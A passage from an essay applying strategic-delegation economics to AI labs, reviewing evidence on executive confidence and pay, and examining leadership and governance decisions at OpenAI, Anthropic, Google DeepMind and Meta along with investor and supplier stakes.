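A board may therefore learn more from what a candidate has done under competitive pressure, especially after a rival cut corners. Interviewers could ask about a time when a competitor released something early and the candidate had to decide whether to follow.

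The result also makes it harder for an appointment to work as a commitment. If a leader's measured attitude to risk is such a weak predictor of how they will race, a competitor that learned of the appointment would have little reason to change its plans.

Temperament could still matter. The test measured how people gamble with small amounts of their own money, and a leader who is happy to bet on a start-up might refuse to endanger other people. The safety-minded leaders in the earlier examples differ from others in how much they mind a disaster or a rival's success, and the experiment measured neither attitude.

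### Overconfident chief executives

Company data give more support to the idea that the person in charge matters. Researchers can't ask thousands of chief executives how confident they are, so they often infer it from how executives handle their stock options. Executives whose wealth already depends heavily on the company would normally cash in valuable options once they can. Those who keep them probably expect the share price to rise further.

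Galasso and Simcoe used this measure in 2011 to study large listed American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents, weighted by citations. The pattern also appeared when they compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies don't fully explain it. The pattern was stronger in more competitive industries.

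In 2012, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh reported similar results for 1993 to 2003, measuring overconfidence by press descriptions of executives as well as by their options. Firms led by overconfident executives invested more in innovation, won more patents and citations, and got more innovation from a given research budget. Their share prices were also more volatile. The gains in innovation appeared only in innovative industries, which presumably include frontier AI.

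These findings don't fit easily with Englmaier's model, in which overoptimistic managers put in less effort because they think they are already ahead. They fit better with managers being confident in the value of their own work. But holding on to stock options doesn't show which of these beliefs a manager has, since someone who expects the company to do well might have either.

Neither study shows that boards chose confident leaders because of their effect on rivals. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that firms hire such leaders because they benefit shareholders by taking on risky projects that a more cautious manager would turn down. A board would want that even if no competitor noticed. A board may also have already decided to pursue a new technology and then looked for an enthusiast to run the project, in which case the patents would result as much from the board's decision as from the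 leader's character.

### Pay that rewards size

Strategic delegation is easier to document when boards do it through contracts. Ritz connects the market-share targets he found in company documents with the price war among American carmakers. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with Toyota's $4,022, and profit margins at several carmakers were low or non-existent. He also cites press reports of investment banks taking work at a loss to move up the industry's rankings. But he calls his evidence selective, and the carmakers' discounts could just as easily reflect unsold cars as bonus plans.

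Rewards for size also appear in industries where a strategic motive seems unlikely. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues cite studies that found pay based on profit and revenue in American gas and electric utilities. Many of those companies had a local monopoly when the studies appeared in the 1990s, so they had few rivals to intimidate. Their boards may have rewarded revenue because it was easy to measure or because bigger companies tend to pay more. A sales bonus alone therefore doesn't show that the owners were thinking about competitors.

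Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that managers' pay rose with rivals' performance, and more so in more competitive industries. Ordinary incentive theory suggests that pay should fall when rivals do well, because comparing a firm with its rivals separates the manager's work from luck that affects the whole industry. Their explanation is that owners want to soften competition, as in the price game, where a manager who gains from a rival's success is reluctant to undercut it.

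The finding has simpler explanations too. When an industry booms, rivals' results improve and other firms offer managers better jobs, so a board may have to raise pay to keep its managers. Boards may also fail to adjust pay for good luck. In either case, pay would rise with rivals' performance even if owners had no interest in how rivals behaved.

Many companies pay their chief executives more when the company's shares outperform those of its peers. In *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans found that these companies routinely publish information that lowers their peers' share prices, sometimes mentioning the peers by name. They seem to target the peers whose losses would benefit the chief executive most. The prices don't recover, which suggests that the information is accurate. This is good evidence that a manager's incentives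 affect how the firm treats its rivals, though the owners may never have intended that effect. A lab leader with similar incentives might be quick to publicise a competitor's safety failures.

### When pay became visible

The closest test of strategic delegation uses a 2006 rule that required listed American companies to disclose more about executive pay. If owners use pay to influence rivals, they should have had more reason to distort it once rivals could read the terms.

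In *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, Bloomfield (2021) found that firms apparently used disclosed pay to commit to competing aggressively. After disclosure rules changed, firms with large market shares in industries that compete on output added revenue-based pay to their chief executives' contracts. Over the same period, competition became more aggressive, with higher spending on production and lower margins. This matches the output game, in which both owners reward sales and both earn less.

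Bloomfield's doctoral thesis, *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (2018), reports that smaller firms and firms that compete on price didn't respond to the rule in this way. Both results fit the theory, because a large firm gains more than a small one from making rivals cut back, and in price competition an aggressive manager would only provoke rivals. Bloomfield also found no evidence that ordinary agency problems explain the change.

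It is the only study discussed here in which owners changed their behaviour when their choices became more visible. If boards rewarded revenue for convenience, they would have no obvious reason to start when competitors became able to read the contracts, and even less reason to start only in large firms that compete on output.

The evidence still has gaps. The rule applied to all listed companies at about the same time, so the test depends on comparing different kinds of firm. American companies also had to start counting stock options as an expense around then, and a deep recession followed in 2008. Either could have affected large producers differently from other firms. Lower margins show that competition became more aggressive overall, but not that any particular firm made a rival retreat. A firm might also have copied its competitors' newly published contracts without any strategic aim.

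Some pay incentives were also partly public before the rule. Morgan Stanley's 2004 shareholder document, for example, listed market share among several factors that affected pay, though a rival would have learned little from it about how much each factor counted. So the study may be a test of what happens when a vague commitment becomes a precise one. That makes it harder to apply to AI labs, because competitors can judge a leader's character only vaguely. They may know that someone is ambitious without knowing whether that person would value the rewards of speed 1.2 or 1.5 times as much as the owner does.

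### Investors who own the rivals too

Owners may also want gentler competition because they hold shares in several competing companies and gain little when one takes business from another. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz reported in 2023 that managers' pay depends less on performance in firms whose shareholders also own more of their competitors. They explain that this could soften competition even if nobody tells managers to go easy on rivals, because managers with weaker incentives make less effort to cut costs, and firms with higher costs compete less fiercely.

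This is evidence that owners' aims affect managers' incentives, but it isn't quite strategic delegation. The investor wants less competition for its own sake, and the weak incentives would reduce competition even if rivals never found out about them.

Economists also disagree about whether common ownership softens competition at all. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu started much of the debate by estimating that common ownership raised ticket prices on the average US airline route by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the data and concluded that the link between prices and the usual measure of common ownership came from the market shares included in that measure, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. Market shares and prices affect each other, so the measure can move with prices even if ownership has no effect.

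Researchers can study whether common ownership weakens managers' incentives without using prices, so that question doesn't depend on the dispute about airline prices. The dispute does leave open whether weaker incentives affect customers much. Large index funds, which hold many of these shared stakes, may also simply look less closely at each company's pay plan. A few large investors with stakes in several AI labs might be more attentive, and could prefer a less combative leader even if no rival responded to the appointment.

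## Who appoints the leaders of AI labs, and for what reasons

A foundation, a trust, a parent company or a founder chooses the leader of a large AI lab. Most investors who would profit from a strategic appointment have no power to make one.

| Lab | Who can replace the leader | Who holds the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The company's board | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director |
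| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust fills four of the seven seats; the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Google DeepMind | The chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive | Musk |

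OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special share would preserve the Foundation's power over the board even if it sold all its other shares. Microsoft owns 27% but does not appoint the board, according to Pritchard (2026) in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*.

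But the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who aren't also on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. They need it because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive,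 owned about 2%.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, and the share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

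In principle, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. In October 2026 this would have been difficult because one of the four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). A tied vote would not have removed Amodei, even though a conflict of interest would presumably have prevented him from using the chief executive's power to break ties.

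### Whether these labs have an owner

In the models, the owner both picks the manager and receives the payoff. At Anthropic, investors receive most of the profit, while trustees appoint most of the board. The theory can still apply, since the owner in Example A also cares about disasters. A trust that wanted only a good outcome for humanity could gain by appointing a leader more or less cautious than itself, if rivals responded in the right way.

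Anthropic has described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a remedy for the ordinary agency problem, meant to keep the company's leaders faithful to its mission. Anthropic explained that the law allowed its directors to consider the public interest but made them accountable only to stockholders, and that it wanted a structure to correct this. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also presents the trust as a supplement to the public benefit corporation form, and describes how it would elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

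The trust's choices look similar. When it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic praised his experience of bringing more than 35 medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of this suggests that the trustees chose directors to alarm or reassure other labs.

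Musk both controls and runs SpaceX, so there is no separate appointment stage. Investors could be said to have appointed him by giving him their money, although a single investor rarely decides who runs a lab, and a sought-after founder can choose among investors. Buyers of Anthropic's ordinary shares accepted similar terms. The company warned them that they generally couldn't affect a vote or the election of a director "regardless of how they vote". In the bargaining models, owners may stop delegating strategically when the manager has this much power over the terms.

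The theory fits Meta and Google DeepMind best, because each has a controlling party that can appoint someone else to run AI. But even at these companies, the person who makes the appointment stays involved in the work. Brin came out of retirement to help with Google's models, so a rival trying to predict Google's behaviour might learn as much from studying him as from studying the lab's official head.

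### What would show a strategic motive

Boards seldom publish detailed reasons for their appointments, and they may choose a bold leader because that person is the most able candidate. Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish this explanation from strategic delegation.

| Evidence | How it would help | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes or messages about how rivals would react to each candidate | They would reveal the motive directly | Directors may mention rivals to justify a choice they have already made |
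| Published pay terms that depend on rivals' results | Rivals could read the terms and adjust | The board may want to filter out luck that affects the whole industry |
| The owner passes over a candidate whose aims are closer to its own | Ordinary delegation favours the closer candidate | The other person may be more able, or better at raising money |
| The owner makes the appointment costly to reverse | A commitment needs this, but hiring for skill doesn't | The candidate may have insisted on it |
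| Rivals change their plans soon afterwards, in the way the owner wanted | The appointment would have had its intended effect | Rivals may be reacting to a product or a deal |

Rivals' own documents, which sometimes emerge in lawsuits, might be the most useful evidence. They could show whether anyone at a competing lab discussed the new leader's character when deciding how fast to go.

Executive pay may soon become easier to study, because Anthropic now has to disclose it as a listed company. Bloomfield's research on the 2006 disclosure rule suggests that boards use pay more strategically once competitors can see it. A bonus tied to rivals' market share or release dates could indicate strategic delegation. A large grant of ordinary shares would be weak evidence of it, since most technology companies pay that way.

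### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was reinstated four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

The independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, prompted OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. The dismissal can look like an attempt to replace a leader inclined to race with a safety-minded one, because Emmett Shear, whom the board named interim chief executive, had publicly favoured slowing AI development.

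Even if safety had been the reason, that wouldn't make the motive strategic. A board that feared its own lab's models would want a more careful leader whether or not competitors noticed. The directors also approached Amodei about leading a merged company, but he declined. A merger would have removed a rival from the race, so the directors would have had no need to influence that rival through an appointment.

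The reinstatement fits the theory better than the dismissal does. The board had the legal power to replace Altman, but OpenAI would have lost much of its staff if the board had used it. Competitors could see this, so anyone who expected Altman to race now had more reason to believe that he would stay. In Example B, a leader who is prone to race needs this kind of protection from removal to make rivals slow down. But at OpenAI the protection came from the loyalty and interests of employees and investors. The directors are unlikely to have planned it, since they had been trying to remove him.

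It is unclear whether the new structure would help a future board. The Foundation's safety committee can now stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) said Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants" and worried that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares.

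More recent additions to OpenAI's boards have ordinary explanations. In July 2026 the company recruited the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, as it considered listing its shares in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the agreement with California required another director who served only the Foundation, and that Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. He was appointed during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI also had reason to reassure the public. The appointment might have reassured other labs too, but that effect would be hard to separate from the others.

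### Google DeepMind in August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and did not take Hassabis's title. People still often call him the lab's chief.

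Pichai and Hassabis explained the change to employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and that Hassabis, who had been spending much of his time on outside engagements, could now give his full attention to shaping the future of artificial general intelligence. Hassabis said he wanted time to focus on the big picture.

In the strategic reading, Alphabet chose someone who would push harder so that other labs would give up ground. In the contest models, an underdog with a single rival does better with a restrained leader, but an underdog with several rivals can do better with a racing-prone one. Google was behind at the time and had several strong rivals, so an owner who thought this way might well have wanted a racing-prone leader.

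But the simpler explanations have more evidence behind them. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) describes a lab that had repeatedly missed release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding. In June the lab had lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Some staff complained that Hassabis was rarely present in the Gemini area and thought Google's California headquarters was taking control from London. Google disputed both points and said the lab would keep its autonomy.

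An owner in Pichai's position would want someone who could get the models out on time even if no competitor ever heard about the appointment. The change also gave OpenAI and Anthropic little new information, and so little reason to revise their plans. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day, and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while".

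Hassabis had handed over Google's model development five weeks before he publicly backed a slowdown on September 12. This affected how much he could promise, and other labs might reasonably have wanted to hear from Pichai or Kavukcuoglu. But if labs negotiate over safety, Segendorff's model suggests that Alphabet would benefit from sending someone like Hassabis, who doesn't decide what the lab does if the talks fail.

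### Meta's choice of Alexandr Wang

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. This looks more like a strategic appointment than any other case here. Mark Zuckerberg was clearly the owner, and the choice was public and expensive. He also passed over experienced researchers inside Meta for an outsider who had built a business rather than frontier models. Rivals could infer that he was willing to spend heavily to catch up.

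Google and OpenAI did change their plans by cutting back their work with Scale AI, but they would have had reason to do so whoever ran Meta's lab, because Meta now owned nearly half of a supplier that handled their data. In the market for researchers, rivals seem to have fought back. Nolan reports that Google improved its pay for some DeepMind staff while Meta was making aggressive offers. If Zuckerberg hoped that appearing determined would make other labs retreat, this was the opposite of the response he wanted, and by the sign rule he would have wanted a less combative leader.

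Wang's skills and his ability to recruit explain the choice at least as well. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many users two months before, and Zuckerberg needed someone who could build a team quickly. Wang knew what data other labs were buying and had raised large sums from investors. Zuckerberg may also have believed that a young founder would work faster than Meta's existing managers. Meta later recovered some ground. According to Nolan, by August 2026 its best model ranked above Google's strongest released model on the index published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The recovery could be due to Wang's leadership, the researchers Meta hired or the computing power it bought.

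The appointment was also a weaker commitment than its price suggests. Meta can't easily get the $14 billion back, but Zuckerberg can overrule Wang on any decision or replace him. A rival planning for the next two years would therefore do better to study Zuckerberg's intentions than Wang's.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a test case for whether safety-minded leaders stay cautious as competition increases. The same founders have led it since 2021, so a change of leader would not explain any difference between what they promised and what they later did.

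In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with the models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was ahead in the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Its listing documents take a similar position. Mowshowitz concludes from them that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

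One explanation is that the founders have gradually come to want what their investors want. Mowshowitz's reading of the documents gives this some support. He finds that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI development. The company warns that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. But a company selling shares has reasons to sound like an ordinary business, and investors can sue over optimistic promises.

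The founders may also have changed their forecast without changing their values. In 2023 it was easier to hope that other labs or governments would adopt similar rules. Three years later, someone who cared just as much about avoiding a catastrophe could conclude that a pause by one lab would achieve little. That conclusion holds in Polborn's model, where the most reckless lab determines the level of danger.

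The revised policy can also be read strategically. It is closer to the conditional caution that was harder to exploit in Example A. However, its condition depends on Anthropic's own lead, whereas the leader in Example A responds to how careful the rival is. A competitor couldn't get Anthropic to delay just by being more careful.

In the same year, however, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nolan reports that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. A leader pretending to have scruples would probably avoid this kind of sacrifice. The founders held firm on what customers could do with the models but gave up an unconditional limit on how fast to build them. A board that picks a leader for caution should ask whether that caution covers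 how AI is used or how fast it is built, because the race models are almost entirely about speed.

The trust did not prevent the change. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to the same month as the change, so the trust either accepted it or did not yet have the power to stop it. The change was public, so any rival that had slowed down because of Anthropic's promise could adjust, which would not have been possible if the change had been a private instruction to ignore the policy.

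### Whether a cautious lab pulls its rivals along

Anthropic has used two opposing arguments about cautious labs, both common in public debate. Amodei has long described a "race to the top", in which a careful lab at the frontier sets an example that customers, employees and governments press other labs to match. The February revision relied on the claim that a lab that holds back alone only lets less careful developers get ahead.

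Each argument holds in some of the models. In Example A, a cautious lab makes its rival more careful. In Example B, the rival speeds up, but only by half as much as the cautious lab slows down, so the danger still falls.

This matters for the claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Slowing down hurts the lab's owner, but it increases the danger only if the rivals who speed up in response are sufficiently less careful. If they replace half of the lost speed, as in Example B, each unit of their speed must be more than twice as dangerous as the cautious lab's. If they replace all of it, any difference in care is enough. People who debate this usually disagree about how careless the other labs are, but they also need to estimate how much of the lost speed those labs would replace.

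The evidence for a race to the top is mainly published documents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first policy. Governments were asking for such documents by then, and OpenAI and Anthropic both made formal commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so Anthropic's example was one influence among several. Publishing a framework also demands much less of a lab than accepting a delay. Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause alone, which had been the most demanding part of the document that others had imitated.

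Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost military business, while its rivals OpenAI, xAI (the company that became SpaceX's AI division), Microsoft, Amazon and Google all signed agreements for classified military use. Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect inside Google, although Google employees had objected to military work since at least 2018, before Anthropic existed. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal, one safety researcher resigned over it, and a group of London staff began a campaign for a union. Google had signed in April and did not back out.

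Researchers' moves to Anthropic are also weak evidence that they prefer cautious labs. The DeepMind employees whom Nolan interviewed mentioned aggressive recruitment, frustration at falling behind and the prospect of getting rich when a lab goes public.

Labs have reacted strongly when a competitor pulled ahead. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and OpenAI declared one in late 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals. These episodes suggest that labs speed up when a rival does, in which case the sign rule favours safety-minded leaders. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have slowed down when Google stumbled in 2026. Google's stumble was an accident, not a policy of restraint, and the other two labs still had each other to worry about. It does suggest that a lab hoping to slow the field would need to persuade more than one rival.

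### Investors with stakes in several labs

Some large companies now have stakes in more than one AI lab. After Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6% of its shares and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares, according to Zinner. Lichtenberg's figures imply a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so Google's holding was worth around $190 billion at the offer price of $83. Microsoft, which also has a stake in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares too, as did the chipmaker Nvidia.

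These shares carry no general votes, so Google can't choose Anthropic's leader. But Alphabet does choose the head of Google DeepMind, and its stake in Anthropic could affect whom it wants there. Example B gives a rough estimate of this effect. If an owner counts 13.4% of the rival's payoff as its own, its best leader goes at a speed of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for an owner without a stake. The speed of its best leader would fall to 0.33, the speed of two faithful leaders, only if the owner held half of the rival. A stake like Google's would therefore weaken an owner's motive to appoint a racing-prone leader, but not remove it.

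Google is a shareholder in Anthropic but also supplies it with computing capacity, which that calculation leaves out. Seven companies bought Anthropic shares in the private sale alongside the listing, and five of them already sell it chips or capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers financing that can help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

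A supplier may therefore want the whole field to go faster. Investors who own shares in several ordinary competitors may prefer gentler competition, but a chipmaker with stakes in several AI labs also earns money whenever any of them builds another data centre, so it benefits when a lab's rivals speed up. If labs match each other's pace, the sign rule implies that the chipmaker would prefer a racing-prone leader at every one of them, while an investor with only shares would prefer the opposite. The chipmaker would still have to weigh the extra sales against a possible disaster.

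Suppliers have no say in appointing Anthropic's leader, but they have influence through contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has put pressure on the company. Still, a lab that depended on a few suppliers for its next data centre might consider their reaction before appointing a leader who planned to buy fewer chips.
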